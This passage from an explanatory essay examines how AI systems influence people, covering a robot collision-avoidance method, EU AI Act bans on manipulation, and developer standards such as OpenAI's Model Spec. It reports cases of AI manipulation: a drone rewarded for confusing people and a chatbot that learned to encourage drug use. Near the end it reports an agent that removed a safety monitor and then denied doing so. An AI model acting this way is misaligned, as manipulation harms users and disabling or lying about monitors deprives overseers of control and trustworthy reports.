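SLIDE was faster than the other safe methods, and its slightly higher collision rate could be due to chance. It also coped with a stubborn partner. In one trial, it tried to get the partner to switch objects, stopped after a few time steps and took a different object itself. Its collision rate doubled with a contrary partner, because the prediction model's training data contained no such behavior. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the more cautious method when predictions go wrong.

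No real people took part. The robot learned only an approximate solution to the game, so the equation's guarantee doesn't strictly apply, as the remaining collisions show. SLIDE also restricts only physical outcomes, which is a bigger gap for limiting influence on learning. A robot could satisfy every constraint while always grabbing first, and so teach its co-worker always to wait. In principle, designers could also count certain beliefs as failures, such as a person's false belief that a drone won't stop for them, but the robot would then have to estimate those beliefs reliably enough to avoid them.

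### What the European Union prohibits

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to *materially distort* people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
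3. It thereby causes them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes someone *significant harm*, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also applies only when there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

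According to the Act's introductory recitals, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and a company can break the rule without intending harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to choose.

Franklin and colleagues criticised the European Parliament's 2023 draft for covering distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. A system could change what someone wants long before the change affects what they do. The final text still refers to behaviour. A regulator could argue that a changed preference eventually distorts behaviour, but the connection would be hard to prove years later.

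#### Would it cover an influential car or tutor?

Sagheb and colleagues' unpredictable drone comes closest to meeting the first condition, because its designers rewarded it for keeping people unsure of its aims. But the people it influenced lost only a little time. A car that delayed drivers in the same way would probably not cause significant harm either, unless the confusion made crashes likely. Article 2(2) also leaves most safety-related AI in cars to separate vehicle legislation and, read literally, exempts it from Article 5.

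The robot arm that exaggerates its bias does no significant harm. A tutor that made children dependent on it would be more serious, and the children's age could bring the tutor under the companion rule. A regulator would still have to show that the tutor caused the dependence and that the dependence was significantly harmful. The Act better fits the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage drug use among the users most likely to welcome it.

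Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time but doubts that it will prevent such harm from long relationships with therapeutic chatbots, where each conversation may seem insignificant. He also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI won't protect them, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen trust. He therefore looks to consumer protection, data protection and medical device law as well. His point about labels is consistent with Smith and colleagues' results, because their warnings pointed out particular tactics.

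### What developers promise

Companies' own standards can cover influence too mild for a legal ban. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It is now organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation.

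That creates a risk of paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage on this risk, which says a model should consider how someone might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, an AI trainer could remind tired Diana why she wanted to exercise, but would have to accept her refusal.

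The guidance is sensible, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have clear-cut answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The new provisions on agency are also defaults. Users and developers can change most of the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), so a company building a companion app might be able to relax the ones that protect its users' independence.

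A written standard also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses to train its assistant, Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document and promises to report such failures openly.

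Reports on a model's behaviour can show whether it flatters or lies. A company would also have to study its users to find out whether the model strengthens their ability to act for themselves. For instance, it could test what they can do after a few months with the model and then without it.
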